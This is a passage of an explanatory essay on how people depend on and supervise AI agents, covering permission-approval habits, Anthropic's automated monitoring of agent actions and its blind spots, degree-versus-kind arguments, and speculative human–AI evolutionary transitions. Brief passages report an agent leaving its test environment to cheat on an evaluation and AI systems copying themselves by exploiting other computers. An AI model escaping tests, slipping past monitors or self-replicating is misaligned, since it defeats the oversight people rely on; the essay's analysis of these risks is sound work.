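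Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't show that users are careless. But approving nearly everything becomes a habit. Doctors face a similar problem with software that warns them about drug interactions. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings in the studies it reviewed.

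Many people eventually stop answering an agent's requests for permission one by one. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it went wrong, which is probably better supervision than approving each action.

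Supervising an agent still requires the person to notice when something is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights, and found that people could trust a plausible plan even when it was wrong. Expert reviewers miss problems too. Tokenfeed, an anonymous website, says in its summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers missed in the company's code. If that is right, companies have a good reason to let AI check AI, which leaves even less of the checking to people.

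At Anthropic, software does most of the checking of AI agents' actions, if only because of the volume. The company's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and checking each one for ten seconds would take about 17,000 people working full time. One system checks actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Another reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

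The software ranks those 50 as the most serious, so they are far more useful to review than a random sample. But the arrangement has the same weakness as Waymo's remote support, where staff mostly see what the car has flagged. If the monitoring software wrongly rates a transcript as harmless, a person is unlikely to read it.

The person who approves an agent's action may also take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the employee behind the wheel but not Uber. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An office worker who has a few seconds to look at an agent's payment before clicking "approve" could end up in a similar position.

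An engineer who uses agents can still direct the work, even if she never types a line of code, provided she chooses the problem, knows what a good solution looks like and sends back a bad one. She resembles an architect, whom we don't think of as an extension of the builders. She needs enough knowledge to reject bad work and enough time to apply that knowledge. In an opinion piece, LeadDev, a publication for software managers, warns that reviewing machine output all day could turn engineers into "assembly-line QA checkers" (QA means quality assurance). The worry is reasonable where managers measure how much code a team approves.

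Today's reviewers mostly learned to judge code by writing it. If new engineers start their careers by reviewing what agents write, they will be like Bainbridge's second generation of plant operators, who had to supervise a process they had never run by hand.

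## Degree or kind: the two arguments tested on the cases

A tenant who turns up a thermostat and an engineer who approves an agent's code both rely on a machine to do part of the work, but they leave very different decisions to it. The table applies the five questions to all six cases.

| Case | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the means? | Whose interests does it serve? | Can the person take the task back? | What fails when it stops? |
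|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling | Occupant, landlord or utility | A designer's rule, or a learned controller within set limits | Occupants and whoever pays for the energy | Hardly, in extreme weather | Comfort, sometimes lives |
| Cars | Driver or passenger | Driver, or software in a driverless taxi | Traveller and operating company | Yes, for people who can drive | Travel, sometimes other people's too |
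| Satellite navigation | Traveller | Software, from a stored map | Mostly the traveller, seldom residents of side streets | Usually | Punctuality, or safety in remote places |
| Smartphones | User, or largely the company in a feed | User or ranking software | User, app makers and advertisers | With difficulty, especially alone | Contact, payments, stored memories |
| Chatbots | User, sometimes with the model's help | Model writes, user decides what to do with it | User and company | Yes, for people who learned the work | Work, and some people's companionship |
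| AI agents | User, in words the model interprets | Model, with few options listed beforehand | User, company, possibly sellers | Yes, while people can still do and judge the work | Errands, and a growing share of some firms' work |

The last three columns don't separate AI from older machines. Phones served advertisers before anyone had a chatbot, and an air conditioner in Phoenix is probably the hardest of these machines to give up, although it decides almost nothing. AI differs more from older machines in the first two columns. An occupant gives a thermostat a number, whereas a user gives an agent a sentence to interpret, and the agent then picks from options that nobody listed. If AI differs in kind from earlier machines, the difference is probably in those two columns.

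### People as cyborgs

The philosopher Andy Clark, who co-invented Otto and his notebook, made the best-known case for continuity in his book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). A cyborg is part organism and part machine, and Clark thinks people have been cyborgs since they learned to speak. In *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (2000), he had already called people "human-technology symbionts", though he had no implants and didn't wear glasses. He argued that speech, counting, writing, printing and digital text each in turn changed how human minds work, as well as how much people could store.

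One of Clark's examples, borrowed from Geoffrey Hinton and other neural network researchers, is long multiplication. Brains are good at completing patterns, such as recalling a song from its first bars, and bad at long chains of logic. Someone who multiplies 667 by 999 on paper starts with 9 × 7, writes down the 3 of 63, carries the 6 and moves on to 9 × 6. Each step is a pattern they know by heart, and the intermediate results are on the paper. Clark concludes that the brain and the paper solve the problem together.

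On this view, someone working with a chatbot is doing what people have always done with pencils. Clark returns to the idea in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), writing that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". He thinks recognising this should change how people see the threats and promises of AI.

A good deal of evidence supports this. People reason better with paper than without it, and professional Go players who studied with AI programs got better at playing without them. But a claim about human nature doesn't establish that the newest tool resembles the older ones or that it is safe.

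Clark also wrote in 2000 that people had always fitted their skills to their tools, but that tools were now starting to adapt to people. He thought such devices would become less like tools and more like parts of the user's mind, since nobody really "uses" their own brain. Social media feeds are a problem for this argument. A feed adapts to its user all day, but it also serves a company that wants to sell advertisements, while a person's hippocampus serves only that person.

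In the University of Cambridge's *Don’t worry about Generative AI. It’s just part of our cyborg-like future*, Steve Watson, who studies AI in education, thinks AI co-evolves with its users, so people should regard it as neither a tool they command nor a force to fear. Users find new ways to phrase requests or get round restrictions, developers adjust the system, and users change their habits again. This is accurate, but it describes smartphone apps just as well, since companies had been adjusting those to their users for years.

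In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (January 2024), Clark himself saw a very large gulf between AI and human minds. He argued that people learn what causes what by doing things and seeing the results, which the chatbots of the time couldn't do. Agents now act and check the results, and some run experiments for AI companies. One of the main gaps Clark named has narrowed in less than three years, though agents still have no body to keep alive, which he also thought important.

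### The fourth discontinuity

The historian Bruce Mazlish made a different argument for continuity, first in a 1967 essay and then in his book *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993). Copernicus undermined the belief in a break between the Earth and the rest of the universe, Darwin the belief in one between humans and animals, and Freud the belief in one between the conscious mind and the impulses beneath it. Mazlish thought the belief in a break between people and machines would be undermined too. His two reasons, given in Explaining the Future's *Fourth Discontinuity*, were that we can no longer think of human beings apart from their machines and that the same scientific concepts explain how both work.

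The Kirkus reviewer of Mazlish's *The Fourth Discontinuity* accepted that people and machines have shaped each other, but thought the idea that they share an essential nature was "destined to remain a metaphor". That criticism was fair in 1993 but is less convincing now that software loosely modelled on nerve cells writes essays. The historical parallel is still weak support for the idea, because Mazlish lists only supposed breaks that were later rejected.

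Mazlish was also comparing machines with people, while most of the dispute about AI is over how new machines compare with old ones. If people and machines lie on a single scale, a machine that can do most of what a person does is about as far from a thermostat as the person is. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), Mazlish thought that computerised robots might become a new species, and that people, growing more mechanical, might turn into another. Like the attacker in Butler's *Erewhon*, he took a difference of degree as a reason to expect upheaval.

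### What past alarms are worth

Perhaps the most familiar argument for staying calm is that people have worried like this before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who refuses the gift of writing because people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories and will seem to know things they don't. *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change* compares his objection with present worries that AI will weaken memory and critical thinking. In 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote a book urging monks to keep copying manuscripts by hand despite the arrival of print, and he had it printed two years later. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* adds more recent worries about calculators, search engines and social media.

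Researchers have tested the worry about calculators fairly thoroughly. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. They found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to harm those skills.

Some of the other alarms were right about what people would lose. Few people now learn long poems by heart, and the scribes lost their profession. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, uses the conservationists' term "shifting baselines" to explain why such losses go unnoticed. A young fisherwoman who has only seen small catches thinks they are normal. In the same way, people born after a skill has died out don't miss it, so their contentment is poor evidence that losing it did no harm.

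Even if every past alarm had been false, it isn't clear how much this should reassure anyone about AI. Suppose there have been ten such alarms, all false. The mathematician Laplace's rule for predicting the next in a run of similar cases adds one to the number of harmless cases and two to the total, then divides the first by the second. The chance that the next machine is harmless would be 11/12, or about 92%.

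But this assumes that the next machine is similar to the earlier ones. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that AI is a different sort of thing, and a 50% chance that it is harmless if so. Their overall estimate that it is harmless should be 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 50%, or about 71%. With a hundred false alarms instead of ten, it would rise only to about 75%, because more history does little to resolve doubt about whether that history applies to AI.

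The reason for that doubt is that writing and print store words, and a calculator does a sum that somebody has decided to do, but none of them can judge whether an argument is any good. *The extended hollowed mind* accepts the comparison with calculators when people hand over a procedure or a search for information, but rejects it when they hand over weighing the material and reaching a conclusion. *Outsourcing cognition* makes a similar distinction, calling notebooks and calculators scaffolds for thinking and generative AI a surrogate. This is too neat, since a student who asks a chatbot for objections to her own essay is using it as a scaffold. But she could also have it write the essay, which a notebook can't do.

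Software took over some judging before language models existed. American lenders have used FICO credit scores since 1989 to help decide who gets a loan. But a credit score uses one formula to estimate one thing, and the lender knows what that is, while people can ask a chatbot to judge almost anything.

Plato's warning about people who seem to know things they don't may fit chatbots better than it fits writing. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot learned less than those who practised with books, and didn't realise it. One experiment doesn't prove lasting harm. Past alarms are weak evidence about whether the new one is true, so people have to judge AI mostly on evidence about AI.

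### Tools and agents

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI is completely new. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a knife is a tool because its owner decides whether to cut salad or murder someone with it, while AI is a knife that can decide this by itself, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He makes the same argument about larger inventions in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. People decided what to print on a printing press and which cities to bomb, but an AI can start to make those decisions itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for Barnes & Noble, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but couldn't write new commentaries on it.

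His claim that "every previous technology in history was a tool in our hands" is too strong. In the third century BC, Ctesibius of Alexandria designed a water clock that worked without anyone guiding each step. It used a float valve much like the one in a modern toilet, and Weber says that people often consider the clock the first feedback mechanism. Similarly, a land mine can kill someone years after the soldier who laid it has gone home.

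John McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that even a thermostat has beliefs. He gave it three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy admitted that he meant this partly as a provocation. His thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything.

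McCarthy thought it was legitimate to say that a machine "thinks" something when this gave the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helped people predict what the machine would do or repair it. It adds little for a thermostat, because anyone can learn how one works. He thought it would be most useful for systems whose structure people know only partly. Language models are a good example, since even their developers can't explain most of their answers step by step. If an agent orders the wrong dinner, "it thought Sam merely disliked peanuts" may be the most practical explanation.

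If a thermostat already has a goal and acts on it, goal-directedness can't be what makes AI new. A fault in McCarthy's own house better illustrates what thermostats lack. A stuck valve made the upstairs too hot. The controller could not shut off the hot water, and it had no way to detect the failure or try anything else. The household solved the problem by turning off the whole system, letting the house cool, and then warming both floors together. The heating system could physically have done the same, but its controls had no instructions for doing so.

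An agent with the same problem might find that solution itself, or it might message a plumber. It might also find a solution that nobody wants, as OpenAI's agent did when it left its test environment to cheat on an evaluation. Harari's comparison with a knife depends on this freedom to choose the means. A thermostat makes decisions too, but only between on and off, and its designer approved both in advance.

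Harari's argument also suggests that AI has interests of its own. In the same talk, according to Digital Watch, he compared it to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom a British king is said to have invited to fight his enemies, and who liked the country and took it. But mercenaries already have ambitions of their own when they are hired. The machines in the table serve users, companies and advertisers, and the recent incidents with agents can be explained without assuming that the agents served their own interests, since people had given them their tasks.

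*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* explains that Henry Farrell and colleagues reject the idea that these systems are agents. They see AI as a social technology that lets people use what other people have learned, like a very sophisticated encyclopedia. That describes a chatbot answering a history question reasonably well, but it fits less well with the newer Go programs, which learned to play without any human games, or with systems that can act for people, such as by ordering dinner.

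### Machines that operate other machines

The philosopher Luciano Floridi classifies technologies by what they connect. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), his first class contains simple tools such as an axe, which a person uses on a tree. The second includes the screwdriver, which a person uses on a screw, itself a piece of technology. In the third, one technology uses another to act on yet another, and no person has to take part, as when software trades shares with other software.

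In a 2017 Project Syndicate article, Floridi warned that any job in which a person serves as an interface was at risk, such as the interface between a GPS and a car. That description fits drivers who follow satellite navigation fairly well, because they take directions from one machine and carry them out on another. Waymo's cars do this without a human driver.

Yet a thermostat also operates a boiler without human intervention, as a governor does a steam engine. Such arrangements could cause serious trouble before language models existed. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a crash in American share prices. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% before recovering much of the loss within minutes.

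Machines can now work together without anyone having designed them to. An engineer has to connect a thermostat to a boiler, normally through a terminal built for the purpose, but an AI agent can use a shopping website designed for people. The website's designers may have relied on customers to notice an absurd price or a duplicate order, and when an agent places the order, there may be no person checking for these errors.

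Floridi expected future smart technologies to be "as stupid as your old car", but still counted delegating sensitive tasks to them among the risks. "Stupid" no longer describes what the best agents can do, but they can still be badly wrong about what a person wants, and people will give them more sensitive tasks as they become more capable.

### Cognition and language

The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles argues that computational media are the first technologies with cognition, meaning they can take in information, interpret it, and act in a context that gives it meaning. In her view, people and these machines form "cognitive assemblages" that now do most of the developed world's work. She calls this relationship technosymbiosis.

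Hayles's definition of cognition includes bacteria, because they swim towards food and away from poison. It is hard to see why it would then exclude a mechanical thermostat, which responds to cold by switching on the heat. She could answer that temperature doesn't matter to a thermostat in the way that food matters to a bacterium's survival. But a laptop's calculations don't obviously matter to the laptop either. The definition seems either to include some machines older than computers or to exclude computers too.

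Hayles's argument about language is stronger. She points out that no other species or technology could previously produce complex texts that make sense as replies to what people write. This ability accounts for much of the change in the table's first column. In 1960 Licklider complained that people had to give a computer every step, and they no longer have to.

Some earlier machines could interpret requests to a limited extent. In 2011 Apple's Siri could set a reminder from a spoken request, though it failed at most things its designers hadn't planned for. In its ability to interpret requests, a language model therefore differs in kind from a thermostat but only in degree from Siri.

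### One system in every case

In 2021 Weber wrote that AI researchers had wanted flexible intelligence that could both play chess and translate languages, but had ended up with "lots of brittle, single-purpose AIs". This is no longer true. Google has put its Gemini models into phones, its maps app and its system for controlling household devices, including thermostats. In 2024 Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving system on Gemini.

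Electricity and the computer chip are at least as general as AI. But somebody has to design an electric motor for each kind of machine, and until recently somebody had to write a program for each task. A language model can begin a new task from a one-sentence description. It may do the task badly, but nobody has to build anything first. Of the properties people put forward as new, this generality and the open choice of means are the hardest to find in the older cases.

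The general model is now used in all six cases, but it doesn't run everything. In the older cases, it is mainly the part that people talk to. Language models seldom control a building's heating directly, and navigation apps don't need one to calculate a route.

If AI took over more of the control, failures in these systems would no longer be independent. A family whose heating fails in January can usually phone a relative and drive over. If the heating, the phone and the car all relied on the same model, one fault could affect all three. The Amazon outage of October 2025 was a mild example from ordinary computing. It disrupted banking apps, messaging apps and internet-connected beds.

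### When differences of degree add up

A middle view is that AI has few wholly new properties, but that several old ones have grown enough to change how people and machines behave together. Clark, one of the main defenders of continuity, uses an argument of this form to explain human intelligence. He suggests that only a small biological change may have allowed our ancestors to start building tools for thinking, and that this difference of degree led to a "sudden, massive leap" in what their minds could do.

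The same thing could happen with the supervision of agents. Suppose that checking a piece of an agent's work takes ten minutes and catches any mistake, while an uncaught mistake wastes 500 minutes. If the chance of a mistake is *p*, skipping the check wastes 500*p* minutes on average. Checking saves time when 500*p* is more than 10, which happens when more than 2% of the pieces contain a mistake.

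| Work containing a mistake | Cost of checking 1,000 tasks | Cost of mistakes if nobody checks | Sensible choice | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10,000 minutes | 12,500 minutes | Check everything | 0 |
| 1.5% | 10,000 minutes | 7,500 minutes | Check nothing | 15 |

The agent has become slightly more accurate, yet more mistakes get through because the person has sensibly stopped checking. This is a threshold effect, since a gradual rise in accuracy leads to a new behaviour, letting the agent work unsupervised. The mistake may also harm someone other than the person who skipped the check. If somebody else loses the 500 minutes, a selfish user has reason to stop checking at a much lower accuracy.

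Real people are less exact. Users of Anthropic's programming agent seem to give it more freedom gradually as they gain experience, and they keep supervising it.

Apparent jumps in published figures also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude led rose steeply during 2026, but this could be a threshold effect, because a task counts as led by Claude only when Claude does most of it. If Claude's share of a typical task rose steadily from 40% to 60%, many tasks would pass the halfway mark at around the same time, and the estimate would rise sharply without any sudden change in Claude's contribution.

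Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models improved smoothly when the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. This is a good reason to distrust some of the jumps, but not all of them, because a nearly correct answer is sometimes useless. If Sam is allergic to peanuts, for example, he can't eat a dinner that is 95% free of them.

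The three views make different predictions. If AI differs only in degree, roughly the position of the essay "AI as Normal Technology", dependence should grow steadily as agents improve, and stronger versions of the old precautions should keep working. If it differs in kind, even weak agents should cause problems that powerful older machines never did, and those problems should disappear when developers remove the new property, for instance by limiting an agent to a short list of approved actions. On the threshold view, weak agents should cause about as much trouble as ordinary software until the trouble increases sharply over a narrow range of ability or use.

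A company could test this by randomly assigning teams to hand over 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of their work to agents for a year, then withdrawing the agents for a week. If output fell roughly in line with the share handed over, that would favour a difference of degree. If the first three groups coped and the 70% group could hardly work at all, that would favour a threshold. If even the 10% group had difficulties that teams losing older software don't have, that would support a difference in kind.

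The company could then give the team its agents back and gradually reduce their share of the work. Krakauer's model of skill predicts that people who have lost an ability regain it only after cutting their use far below the level at which they lost it. If a team coped well when the agents' share was rising and had reached 50%, but later recovered only when it fell to 20%, that would be strong evidence that the team had crossed a threshold.

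The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is a small step towards such an experiment. Its doctors' performance ended close to its starting level, which is slight evidence against a threshold for that tool and that length of use. However, the doctors still did the whole examination themselves. The threshold view seems the most plausible of the three for agents that do most of a job, but it rests more on calculations like the one about checking than on measurements of what people can no longer do.

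## Whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary unit

A team that can't work without its AI agents is still a group of people using software. Some evolutionary biologists have asked whether people and AI could go further and become one unit of evolution, as two microbes did when they formed the first complex cell. Paul Rainey, who studies microbial evolution in Plön, Germany, has worked out in some detail what this would require. He doesn't predict that it will happen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). But he thinks people might not recognise it if it did, because AI began as a tool.

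### How two microbes became one organism

About two billion years ago, a bacterium formed a permanent partnership with an archaeon, a single-celled microbe that looks much like a bacterium but is only distantly related to bacteria. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in the cells of animals and plants. They have lost most of their genes and can't live alone. When a cell divides, both new cells get some of its mitochondria, so the partners now leave descendants together.

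Biologists still disagree about the order of events. Some theories put the bacterium's arrival near the beginning, while others suggest that the archaeon was already fairly complex when the bacterium arrived (Rao, *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, 2026).

The union of an archaeon and a bacterium was a major evolutionary transition in individuality, meaning that things which once reproduced separately became parts of a larger individual. Genes had earlier joined into chromosomes, and cells later joined into animals and plants. When closely related cells join, biologists mainly have to explain how the group came to reproduce. For the archaeon and the bacterium, which could each reproduce already, they have to explain how the two came to reproduce together. A union of people and AI would also join unlike things.

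### The test for a new individual

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) applies the usual conditions for natural selection to a combination as well as to its parts. Combinations must differ in ways that affect their success, and they must produce new combinations that resemble them. Honeybee colonies meet these conditions because they vary and found new colonies, whose bees descend from the same queen.

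Dependence alone doesn't make people and machines a single evolutionary unit. Many people in Phoenix need air conditioning to survive a July heat wave, but their children don't inherit air conditioners at birth, with slight variations, as they inherit genes.

The partners don't have to arrange their joint reproduction themselves. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment in which Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green. An equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and used samples from each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest wells, the mixture lasted.

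The two strains had no particular tendency to live together. The experimenters supplied reproduction by transferring samples, and a rough kind of heredity by starting each new well with cells from an old one. Rainey calls this outside help scaffolding. Models suggest that if it lasts long enough, the partners can evolve ways of keeping the mixture stable without it. He thinks laws and customs could provide the scaffolding for people and AI.

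### Hammers, languages and phones

Tools and language have changed human evolution by affecting which people survived and had children. But a child can learn to make a hammer from a neighbour, and the children of immigrants may grow up speaking a language their parents hardly know. Because people pass their genes only to their own children but can pass tools and words to almost anyone, a person and a hammer don't leave descendants as a pair.

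Phones come slightly closer. Rainey points out that they already influence whom people meet, how they travel and how they look after their health, and that parents often hand down an old phone with its apps still on it. However, no rule makes the child keep the apps. Whether the phone is a helpful partner or a parasite doesn't affect the test, because either can live with a host for a very long time without the two reproducing as a single unit.

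Something that begins inside a living thing can also become a separate lineage. Most cancers die with the animal they arose in, but one in dogs and others in Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from animal to animal and evolve separately. Those cancers pass the test by themselves, as parasites. Rainey is interested in the opposite outcome, where something people have made becomes part of how they reproduce. He calls this an autogenic transition, one that starts from within.

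### Lasting, reproducing and inherited AI

Rainey considers three ways in which AI might become part of a new individual. One is a lasting AI system that influences people for generations. It has no offspring, but it keeps its improvements because developers retrain and update it. Today's large language models roughly fit this description.

In their 2025 essay *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Michael Hochberg, a biologist at the University of Montpellier, imagine a "globally embedded" AI that doesn't copy itself but works as one system, advising people and mediating between them (opening reprinted in a blog post of the same title, Bownds, 2025). People would supply the reproduction and energy, and the AI would serve as the information hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Rainey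 and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partner, career and education, and in their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

A lasting AI might greatly change which people have the most children, but that wouldn't make people and AI a single evolutionary unit by the test in Rainey's later paper. The AI has no offspring, so the combination can't have any either. The ice ages also greatly changed which people had the most children, without making people and glaciers one organism. Rainey considers a borderline case in which institutions allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Even then, he says, only the people would reproduce. He thinks such an AI could be scaffolding for a transition without completing one.

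AI systems might instead copy themselves with small variations, and the versions that spread best would become common. People could then pair with these lineages, as the archaeon did with the bacterium. The pairs would pass the test if particular AI lineages stayed with particular human lineages. But what helped an AI lineage spread might harm its human partners, as a wasp that laid eggs in every flower would harm the fig. Rainey expects such partnerships would need a way to punish cheating or change partners.

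He considers inherited AI the clearest candidate. Suppose the law requires everyone to have an AI assistant and parents to copy its contents to their child's device. A mother's assistant may have learned over thirty years how she saves money, which illnesses run in her family and what kind of advice she listens to. Her daughter starts with all of this, adds to it, and passes it on to her own children. Because of the copying rule, families with their assistants would vary, reproduce and resemble the families they came from, even though nobody had put AI into human cells.

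The same law could apply to hammers, but Rainey thinks AI is different because it learns from its owner and responds at once, so owner and AI could adapt to each other quickly. He suggests that copying the AI from only one parent might work best, as children normally get their mitochondria only from their mother, which avoids conflict between two sets. He also worries that a government or religious group could alter what parents pass on.

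### Twenty generations with the same assistant

Suppose that couples who pass on one AI system have 2.1 children on average, perhaps because it is good at helping people find partners, while other couples have 2.0. The ratio of the first group to the second grows by a factor of 2.1/2.0, or 1.05, each generation. Over twenty generations, it grows by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. If the two groups started out equal in size, the first would then make up about 73% of the population.

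Having more children spreads the system only if those children keep it. Suppose 1,000 couples with the system have 2,100 children and 1,000 couples without it have 2,000. If all 4,100 children choose freely and are equally likely to pick either option, about 2,050 will use the system, which is half, the same share as in their parents' generation.

A little free choice is enough to limit the advantage. The table assumes that the groups start out equal and don't intermarry.

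| How children get their AI | Share with the favoured system after 20 generations | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| All keep their parents' system | 73% | Nearly everyone |
| 90% keep it, 10% choose at random | 59% | About 60% |
| All choose at random | 50% | 50% |

Twenty generations is also more than 500 years, whereas OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. A family's AI could stay recognisably the same only if its memories and habits survived a long series of new models. If the family changed models once a year, and each change preserved 95% of the old assistant's distinctive traits, less than a quarter of the original traits would be left after 28 years, or about one generation, which is too little for selection to build on.

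### Firms that could have offspring

Companies might pass the test faster than families. They already vary and compete, but they seldom produce new companies that resemble them, because doing so requires training people in habits nobody has fully written down. If AI systems held those habits, owners could copy them. Rainey credits Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna for help with this idea, which Schönfeldt develops in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*.

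A bookkeeping firm might have three employees and twenty AI agents that have learned its prices, standards and way of chasing late payments. If the owners copy the agents, hire three people in another city and have the copies train them, the new firm starts with most of the old one's habits, including the bad ones. If firms that are good at founding such copies multiply while others close, selection is acting on the firms and could have an effect within years.

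The new employees needn't be related to the old ones, so the firm inherits nearly everything through its software. The firm would still need people, but any of them could be replaced. Rainey expects such firms to select and keep employees according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

Fast-food chains have copied their procedures from one restaurant to another for decades without AI, and explaining them has not required a new theory of evolution. When a chain with one head office opens a restaurant, it is more like a tree growing a branch than producing a seedling, because the head office can change every restaurant at once. A company that ran all its copies on one centrally updated AI model would be similar. Schönfeldt's argument requires firms that become separate and then found other firms of their own. His results are theoretical, and he describes them as preliminary. Researchers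 could use them as a reason to check whether AI makes founding a similar company much cheaper than expanding an existing one.

### Which partner ends up in command

In the known major transitions, the parts lost much of their independence. Most cells in an animal's body, for instance, leave no descendants beyond it, while eggs and sperm carry the animal's genes to the next generation. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Rainey warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up controlling the result. People could make AI, merge with it and become like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate.

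The warning is reasonable, but the cell is an awkward example of it. The archaeon may have begun the partnership by engulfing the bacterium, and in that case the partner that started the transition ended up in control. It is also hard to say how much each partner contributed. According to *Origin of eukaryotes from within archaea*, the genes that handle information in complex cells come mostly from the archaeon, but genes of bacterial origin, which do more of the everyday chemistry, outnumber them by about three to one. Mitochondria are extremely numerous, so the bacterium did very well by the usual evolutionary measure. But it lost the ability to live on its own, and that loss would presumably matter more to people.

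Hochberg is calmer, saying in the Max Planck Institute's 2025 announcement that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many transitions reduced autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. That is true of the whole, but it is little evidence of whether the parts would have agreed to the change. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that he and Rainey also want people to steer the process to preserve human agency.

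### Bred or evolving

The proposal is speculative. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the 2023 journal issue that included Rainey's paper, places it in a more speculative line of enquiry than the ones before it. Interest has grown since. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports that a working group met in September 2026 to discuss whether people and AI could combine as the two microbes did, and that the group plans a position paper. Google partly funded the meeting and employs two of its four organisers. The Max Planck Institute also announced a workshop in Plön for November 2026, but no report of it seems to have appeared by early December.

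One objection is that people design AI, so it doesn't evolve the way microbes do. Engineers decide what to change in the next model, and companies decide which models to keep. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone imposing it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", that the paper exaggerated how close AI is to evolving dangerously on its own.

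Müller and colleagues, in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. They add that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when an AI system becomes able to evolve.

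Deliberate choice doesn't rule out evolution. Dogs evolved even though people bred them for particular jobs. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, points out that design can even speed evolution up, since developers don't have to wait for a lucky mutation. But as long as people control the copying of AI, they can also stop it. Inherited AI of the kind Rainey describes would need a law or a very strong custom, and a parliament could repeal the law long before twenty generations had passed.

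### Culture moves faster than families

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that biologists should not apply this theory to human societies, because societies seldom reproduce. He draws on Daniel McShea, who applies to societies Leigh Van Valen's distinction between succeeding under natural selection by lasting, by growing and by reproducing. A microbe can outlast its rivals by sealing itself in a protective shell, an aspen can spread across a hillside, and other organisms have many offspring. Human societies mostly last or grow, but McShea thinks only reproduction builds complex adaptations, because it keeps producing new variants for selection to work on.

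Nejad Kourki's objection applies well to a lasting AI system and to a company with one central model, though he isn't writing about AI. It is weaker against inherited AI, since families do reproduce. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Nejad Kourki also discusses, has a better objection to that case. People learn from many members of their community, so most cultural traits have no clear parent. A girl who inherits her mother's assistant will still have friends with different ones and see advertisements for the latest model. She could choose one of those instead, and free choice of this kind wiped out the advantage in the example.

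A popular AI system also doesn't need to affect family size to spread. It could reach most of the world within ten years because people like it. In that time, a 5% difference in births would have almost no effect. Tim Waring's rival hypothesis fits this better. In a talk summarised by the research institute KLI, he proposes that the main way people inherit what they need is shifting from genes to culture. If he is right, biologists will learn less and less from counting children about which ways of living with AI become common.

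### One lineage without one mind

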